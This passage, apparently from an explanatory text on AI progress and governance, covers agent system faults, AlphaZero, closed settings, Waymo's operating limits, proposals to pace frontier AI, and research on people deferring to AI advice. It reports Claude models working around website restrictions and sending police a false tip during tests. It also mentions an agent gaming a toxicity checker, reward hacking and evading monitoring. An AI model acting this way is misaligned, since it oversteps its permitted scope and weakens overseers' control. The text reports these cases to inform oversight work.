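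Inspection gets harder as the number of services grows. Five services have 10 possible pairs, and 50 have 1,225. Some faults also do not appear in any single service or message. For example, the molecule designer might keep adjusting its proposals until the toxicity service passes them. If the toxicity service fails to detect some poisons, the designer will gradually arrive at them, and the team will receive poisonous molecules with excellent safety scores. The team could catch this fault by also testing the system as a whole, sending a random sample of molecules for laboratory tests that neither service can influence.

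The team can also break the loop at its most important link by requiring a scientist's signature before the ordering service can act. The other four could still exchange messages overnight, but nothing would happen in the laboratory until a scientist approved the order.

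## AI confined to closed settings

AI could also stay bounded because it works well only in closed settings, such as board games, where the rules and the measure of success are fixed in advance. This prediction assumes that success in closed settings does not carry over to open ones. Some people hope to make capable AI safe by confining it to a closed setting. Their plan assumes that they can keep the setting closed.

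### Why fixed rules help machines

A short description can capture everything that matters about a chess position. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and get exact feedback on the result. Practice therefore takes few resources, and a lost game harms nobody. There are few surprises because an opponent cannot introduce a new kind of piece.

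A closed setting can still be enormous. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on how programs learn games, gives the number of possible positions as about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A program can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to learn patterns that also work in positions it has never seen. The patterns usually work there too, because every new position obeys the same rules.

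### How AlphaZero learned by playing itself

AlphaZero is the clearest example of a program that exploits these properties. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it learned three games without studying human play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The program then searches the most promising continuations to compute a better probability, π, for each move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z of 1, 0 or −1.

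Training adjusts the network to reduce an error that, apart from a small technical term, is

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part penalises the network for predicting the result wrongly. If it valued a position at 0.6 for one side and that side lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, compared with 0.16 if that side won. The second part, a sum over all the moves, grows when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search rated highly. A better network improves the next search, which provides better examples to learn from.

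AlphaZero's search requires fixed rules, because the program has to compute exactly which position would follow each move. Self-play gives it an opponent of equal strength at every stage of training. After training, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the chess engine Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero won their match because it was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

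The same design worked for chess, shogi and Go, but AlphaZero had to learn each game from scratch.

### Households and patients

Suppose a family asks a robot to tidy the kitchen. Nobody can list everything it might find there. Throwing away a crumpled tissue is almost always right, but one day there might be a hearing aid wrapped in it. The family may disagree about what counts as tidy, and may not notice a mistake for a week. The robot could practise in a simulated kitchen, but the simulation would contain only the surprises its programmers had thought of.

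Advising a patient about a knee operation is harder still. She may not mention that she cares for her husband and cannot spend six weeks recovering. Success also depends on what she wants to be able to do with her knee. She may not know for years whether the operation helped, and nobody will know how she would have fared without it, whereas a chess program can go back and try the other move.

Language models can already discuss all of this, because they learned from human writing instead of from self-play. But no program can reliably grade their advice.

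### Enveloping

People can often avoid the difficulties of an open setting by changing the surroundings to suit the machine. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) calls this enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is a sealed box in which jets of water clean the plates, even though the machine cannot recognise a plate. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Floridi's book points out that the result looks the same as washing by hand, but the process is completely different. On this view, much of AI's success comes from people preparing places where machines can act effectively without intelligence.

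A warehouse is a larger envelope. The owner can put a code on every shelf, mark routes on the floor and keep people out of the robots' way. A robot then only has to read codes and follow routes, which is much easier than finding a toy in a stranger's attic. Companies that run driverless cars map the streets first, so the car can compare what it senses with the map. Floridi argues that enveloping has spread from appliances and industrial buildings to everyday surroundings.

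If he is right, AI could become very common in daily life without learning to cope with open settings, because people would turn those settings into closed ones. Language models fit this account less well, since they can work with ordinary emails and documents that nobody prepared for a machine. They still benefit from preparation. The Google agents that built an operating system, for example, worked from thousands of lines of instructions.

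### When people have to adapt to the envelope

Floridi describes information technologies as "environmental forces" rather than mere tools. This matters ethically because people cannot leave their environment as easily as they can put down a tool. A dishwasher's owner needs little more than dishwasher-safe plates, but warehouse staff may have to walk routes and keep a pace that suit the robots. An envelope around a public service affects people who never agreed to it.

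Suppose a clinic with 20,000 patients replaces its receptionist with a booking program that offers twelve reasons for a visit. Patients now have to work out for themselves what they need, which the receptionist used to do for them. If 95% of patients fit one of the twelve reasons, 1,000 do not, and these are likely to include people with rare or multiple illnesses. Some will pick the wrong reason and others will give up. The clinic won't see these failures in its records, because every completed booking has one of the twelve reasons.

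Adapting to a system can help people, as when drivers adapt to standard road signs and nearly everyone benefits. Asking people to adapt is easiest to justify when they benefit themselves and can refuse. The clinic could keep a staffed telephone line for patients who do not fit the form, although that would use some of the money the program saved.

### Does success stay in closed settings?

Formal mathematics is a good test because it is closed in the same way as chess. Mathematicians write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this check is far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

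On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

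Computers did most of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right theorem, and several independent programs checked the steps. Two of those programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. A person still had to judge whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted that statement as part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, but nobody could write a comparable statement of what it means to run a household well.

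Both narrow and general systems have succeeded in formal mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which worked only on proofs in Lean, combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and helped reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Claude is a general model that people also use for programming and everyday questions. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude from a simpler problem toward a setting that might let two ideas combine, and he says that one crucial late step was Claude's suggestion.

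His expertise makes it hard to say how much Claude could have done alone. The work took months, according to a survey of reactions to the proof in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence of what AI can do with little human guidance, because most of them came from a single prompt.

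The strongest systems today are general models, so unlike AlphaZero they can excel in a closed setting and also work outside it. This breadth may have helped with the Riemann hypothesis, since one number theorist told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

A model that can prove theorems may still be much worse at work that no computer can grade. Even within mathematics, the part that requires human judgement is taking longer. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Checking the proof took one day, but Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

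### Can people keep a setting closed?

A chess program can affect the game only by choosing a legal move. An AI agent with a computer and a network connection can do far more, so its setting is closed only if somebody has blocked every way for it to act outside that setting.

Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and in some cases the model worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

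Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The task was an exercise, but the web form went to real police officers.

Anthropic had deliberately allowed internet access in some evaluations so that it could grade Claude on realistic tasks, but other tests had access by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. The company's first search for such cases missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had access, so for a time it did not know which of its tests were closed.

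Mistakes like these become likely when a company runs many tests. If one test in 10,000 has a faulty barrier, a company that runs 100,000 tests will have about ten with faulty barriers.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, because customers use these models on real websites. Rijo also points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. The October report is therefore good evidence that such barriers can fail, but it does not show how often they do.

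A closed setting is still possible. A computer with no network connection is much harder to escape from, and it is enough for work such as checking proofs. It is of little use for booking travel or running a business, so the stricter the confinement, the fewer jobs the AI can do.

### How a driverless taxi's boundary works

Engineers and regulators define the boundary for driverless taxis in detail. California law calls it the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work properly. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the limits for the company's cars in the state.

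| Condition | Where and when Waymo's cars may drive without a human driver |
|---|---|
| Area | Only inside the region on an approved map |
| Roads | All types that a taxi would use, including freeways and car parks |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Time | Day and night |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road |

A car can check the area limit by comparing its position with the map. The snow limit is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide when snow has become "widespread", and it may start falling halfway through a trip. So a car that meets conditions outside its limits is designed to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop. Claude could also have stopped when it met a restriction on a website, but in some cases it looked for a way around it.

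Waymo can impose tighter limits of its own at certain times, near certain road features or in bad weather. Its cars also tend to slow down as fog or rain gets heavier.

These limits exclude snow and unmapped towns, but pedestrians can still do things that no engineer has listed, so the streets are not a closed setting. In January 2026, Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) put its paid driverless trips at more than 450,000 a week across four states. At that rate, an event that happens once in a million trips would happen about 23 times a year.

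Waymo widens the boundary in stages. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area that included San Diego and Sacramento, and a new type of vehicle. In January 2026, Waymo asked a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan, and anyone could object within 20 days. The company also tests its technology in each new area before starting driverless service there. It first offered Bay Area freeway routes on select trips and planned to extend them to more riders over time, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

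Snow is the next limit Waymo may try to remove. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that the company has tested in Michigan and in Buffalo, New York, and plans to open a service in Munich in late 2027. Under European rules, a driverless car's licence covers the weather in which it may operate, so Waymo will not be able to decide alone when its cars are ready for winter in Munich.

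## Limits set by companies and governments

The date of superintelligence depends partly on what companies and governments allow. Waymo needs a regulator's approval before it offers driverless rides in a new part of California, but no US agency has to approve the training of a more capable AI model. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so a forecast based only on the technology would be ten years too early.

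### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | How to check it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All training of more capable models, or all research toward them | Inspect data centres for large training runs | An agreed date or a safety milestone |
| Slower pace | How soon one model can help to build the next | Audit which models researchers use, and when | Each wait expires, but the rule continues until somebody repeals it |
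| Capability ceiling | Any model beyond a set score | Test models during and after training | Better ways to understand and monitor AI |
| Limit on computing | The chips or operations available for training or research | Count chips and measure electricity use | A new agreement |
| Ban on certain uses | What people may do with a model, such as automate court rulings | Inspect products and investigate complaints | A change in the law |

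Most bans on particular uses of AI hardly affect when superintelligence might arrive, because developers can keep making the underlying models more capable. The exception is a ban on using AI for AI research. Many forecasts of early superintelligence depend on AI helping to build better AI, and such a ban would slow that process.

### The plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others, recommends, rather than predicts, that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would then build more capable AI slowly, over perhaps a decade, instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to disclose everything except model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that outsiders can check their work. The slowdown would give researchers time to make AI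 safe and governments time to prepare for job losses. Life still changes enormously in the scenario, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he would start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

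The authors told Axios they expected political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Governments may also have less time than the scenario allows. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so governments might have to agree within months.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI's capabilities were advancing too fast for work on preventing harm to keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay lasts at least six weeks. In remarks quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*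 (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November, so the delayed model should be better than the one they would have trained in the autumn.

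Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of using the new model for research. How much this delays progress depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up the work. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one, an invented figure, then 42 days without it would delay progress by about two and a half days. If it would make research 50% faster, the delay would be 21 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right even if Lifland's estimate is too. Releasing a model six weeks late may lose a company customers to a rival but barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

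A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had a new internal model in November, but no public evidence settles it.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed an industry-wide rule requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

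Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. Lifland assumes that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

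The total delay can exceed a single wait because each new model starts another one, and slower research makes the next model arrive later. But it doesn't grow very large, because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that a slower pace might add a year or two, but on these estimates his waiting period would not add that much.

The close agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that they are right, because both depend on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up research. Under an earlier version of that model, the recent speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely.

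### A ceiling based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a capability ceiling. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed to measure capability partly by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next. Its loss on one fragment is

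loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually followed. Researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the correct fragment a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure in another form, e^loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

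OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

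OpenAI could reach that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would stop at a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to continue. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone, which is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Chain-of-thought monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A commenter there objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.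 Without an agreed test, companies might argue about whether they had reached the milestone just when they were most eager to continue.

A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers a limit based on loss to one based on computing power, because AI research has sped up largely by using that power more efficiently. Better methods lower the loss even when a company buys no more chips.

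### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

A limit on loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from his article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, whereas o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A rule against any loss below 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

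Companies could also manipulate the figure by changing how they train or test a model, so that it seems worse at prediction than it is and stays within the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

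Even honest companies can get figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104, the one that splits it into 130 fragments averages 0.80 per fragment, and the one that splits it into 160 averages 0.65. A shared test for all companies could fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare one fairly easily.

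Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reward hacking, for example, comes from this kind of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit alone would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they warn that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit would not block the most direct route to faster progress.

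### The arguments for and against slowing down

Supporters of a slower pace argue that safety research and public institutions need time that the current race doesn't give them. Some think slowing down isn't enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop instead of slowing down. The comparison is persuasive only if the danger is close and nobody can see it coming. Amodei believes careful developers can detect and reduce the risks as they go.

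Rivalry between states is the most serious practical obstacle. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States could lose it within a year if it slowed down alone. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but he appears to think that careful American companies could make the risks very small without much of it. Their disagreement about China therefore depends mostly on how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

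Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, after two years the limit would allow a model that used to need 36 times as much compute. The AI Futures Project would therefore limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which would also slow the search for better algorithms.

Under a ceiling on training, researchers keep finding better methods that they cannot yet use, so capabilities could jump when the ceiling ends or if a company breaks the agreement. Spies could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues accept this risk because the ceiling would be harmful overall only if the jump did more damage than the extra time had prevented.

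Delay also harms people who are waiting for cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm would be smaller if AI below the limit could still find many of the cures, as Aguirre hopes AI tools will.

Limits also give power to whoever sets them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit that stopped competitors from catching up would protect its lead. An unrestricted race could also concentrate power, if one company or country reached superintelligence first. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to have independent regulators set the limits, rather than a reason to have no limits.

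### Which commitments restrict development now

| Commitment or rule | What it does | Who enforces it | Restricts frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Postpones one pretraining run until at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Yes, briefly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for two weeks | Anthropic | Yes, slightly |
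| US export controls | Restrict China's access to advanced chips | US government | Yes, in China |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commits companies to safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 | Makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | California | No |

OpenAI also restricted itself for a time. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt it competitively. They did not name any outside body that had verified the pause. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but that restricts customers more than researchers.

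Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed under the White House Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors might find a reason to stop a training run, but the Accord is voluntary. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the publishing and reporting duties in California's law and similar duties that begin in New York in January 2027. These laws could make companies more careful by exposing poor practices, but a company can comply and still train a more capable model. The new hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents also lets them share information, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

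Amodei wants Congress to go further and let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over officials' judgements because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor.

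## How people decide when a machine advises them

Limits on training more capable models would hardly affect the software that already helps people choose a route, decide on a treatment or reply to an angry relative. A person formally makes these decisions, so the outcome depends on whether they follow the advice.

Many people now ask chatbots for help with personal decisions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* cites reporting that users start with questions such as what to cook and gradually move on to careers, money and relationships.

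### Information, ranking, recommendation and default

| Setting | Information | Ranking | Recommendation | Default that acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Shows heavy traffic | Lists three routes, fastest first | Highlights one route | Switches to a new route during the trip |
| Shopping | Gives prices and sizes | Orders 400 phones | Picks a "best buy" | Sends more coffee every month |
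| Medicine | Displays a blood result | Puts urgent scans first | Suggests a diagnosis | Renews a prescription |
| School | Marks wrong answers | Orders exercises by difficulty | Suggests the next topic | Moves the pupil to the next topic |
| Work | Summarises an email thread | Puts important messages first | Drafts a reply | Sends the reply after ten minutes |
| Money | Reports last month's spending | Lists funds by past return | Suggests a fund | Moves spare cash into savings |

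The person has less to do in each column than in the one before. A shopper with a table of prices still has to compare the phones. With a ranking of 400 phones, most shoppers will look only at the first few, so the order can largely determine which one they buy, even though every phone is on the list. Someone still has to accept a recommendation, but a default takes effect if nobody objects.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of law and technology, distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, and a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. A doctor who signs every prescription is in the loop, while one who has a week to cancel automatic renewals is on the loop. The second arrangement saves time but works only if the doctor notices when a patient's prescription should stop.

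### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by asking for a judgement, showing the machine's advice and then asking again. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, researchers can better separate automation bias from other errors of thinking if they count only the cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

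*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its experiment captured only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It did not capture errors of omission, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it.

The opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice. A driver who once got stuck on a suggested short cut may ignore the next ten suggestions, even if nine would have saved time. Warning people to be more sceptical can therefore make their decisions worse, because they may reject more good advice as well as more bad.

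### When does review help?

Suppose a machine gives advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. A person reviews all of it, rejects 5% of the good advice and corrects 20% of the bad. The review turns 45 right answers wrong and fixes 20 wrong ones, so together they get 900 − 45 + 20 = 875 right, 25 fewer than the machine alone. If the person would have got 800 right without the machine, the advice improved the person's results, even though the person's review made the final answers worse than the machine's.

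Let a be the share of advice that is right, c the share of bad advice the reviewer corrects and r the share of good advice the reviewer rejects. Review increases the number of right answers if

c / r > a / (1 − a)

When the machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves on it only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a piece of bad advice as to reject a piece of good advice. The reviewer in the example is only four times as likely. The same reviewer would break even with a machine that was right 80% of the time and would improve on a less accurate one. With a machine that was right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so review becomes harder to justify as the advice gets better, unless the reviewer improves too.

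| Arrangement | Good advice rejected | Bad advice corrected | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Original reviewer | 45 | 20 | 875 |
| Reviewer corrects half of the bad advice | 45 | 50 | 905 |
| Reviewer rejects only 1% of the good advice | 9 | 20 | 911 |
| Original reviewer checks only the 200 least certain cases, 60 of them wrong | 7 | 12 | 905 |

The last arrangement helps even if the reviewer gets no better, because the machine is right in only 70% of the cases the reviewer sees. But it requires a machine that can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

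Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 20 repaired mistakes were missed cancers and the 45 new ones were unnecessary scans, most patients would want the review. The original reviewer is worth having if a repaired mistake would have done more than 2.25 times as much harm as a new one.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Experiments often show the same pattern as the example. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (Hedges' g) but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

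The result depended on who was better at the task. Where AI alone beat people alone, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI. Where people were better, it scored 0.46 above them. One research team used the same type of experiment on two of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

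Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In over 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked small samples. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of AI alone.

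*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors that had a similar result. Researchers randomly gave half of the doctors a chatbot and asked all of them to diagnose written cases. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who had the chatbot gained almost nothing from it, even though the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

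Comparing an advised person with the better of the person or the machine working alone is a demanding test. A hospital may not know in advance which will do better, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing what a patient avoids mentioning. On average, advice does improve people's decisions, which is what matters in practice where the law requires a person to decide.

Dividing the work may be better than having one side check the other. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a version of this idea. When participants saw the AI's two likeliest answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, and by 5.3 points, which could be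 chance, on questions it had got wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers showed no such imbalance, presumably because they had nothing to copy.

### Why people accept wrong answers

*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points above the no-chatbot level when the chatbot was right, and 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. Consulting the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

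Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning, but says that deferring can be rational when the AI is more accurate.

Their figures support that concession. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have raised the average score on these puzzles. But people did not reliably notice which answers were wrong.

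Bonuses and feedback help people reject faulty advice. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned a bonus for right answers and learned at once whether each answer was correct. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that these incentives raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. If the reviewer in the 1,000-case example improved by that much at correcting bad advice, the number of correct decisions would rise from 875 to 897, still slightly fewer than the machine gets right alone.

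Feedback seems to matter most when people have to learn whether an adviser is any good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that always argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned to tell them apart. Trust was high at first and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

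The first of these experiments studied 123 psychology students. Five short conversations are also far fewer than a regular user has. But regular users often get no feedback either. For example, someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice never finds out how it would have gone if they had stayed.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines,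 refusals fell from 35% to 1%.

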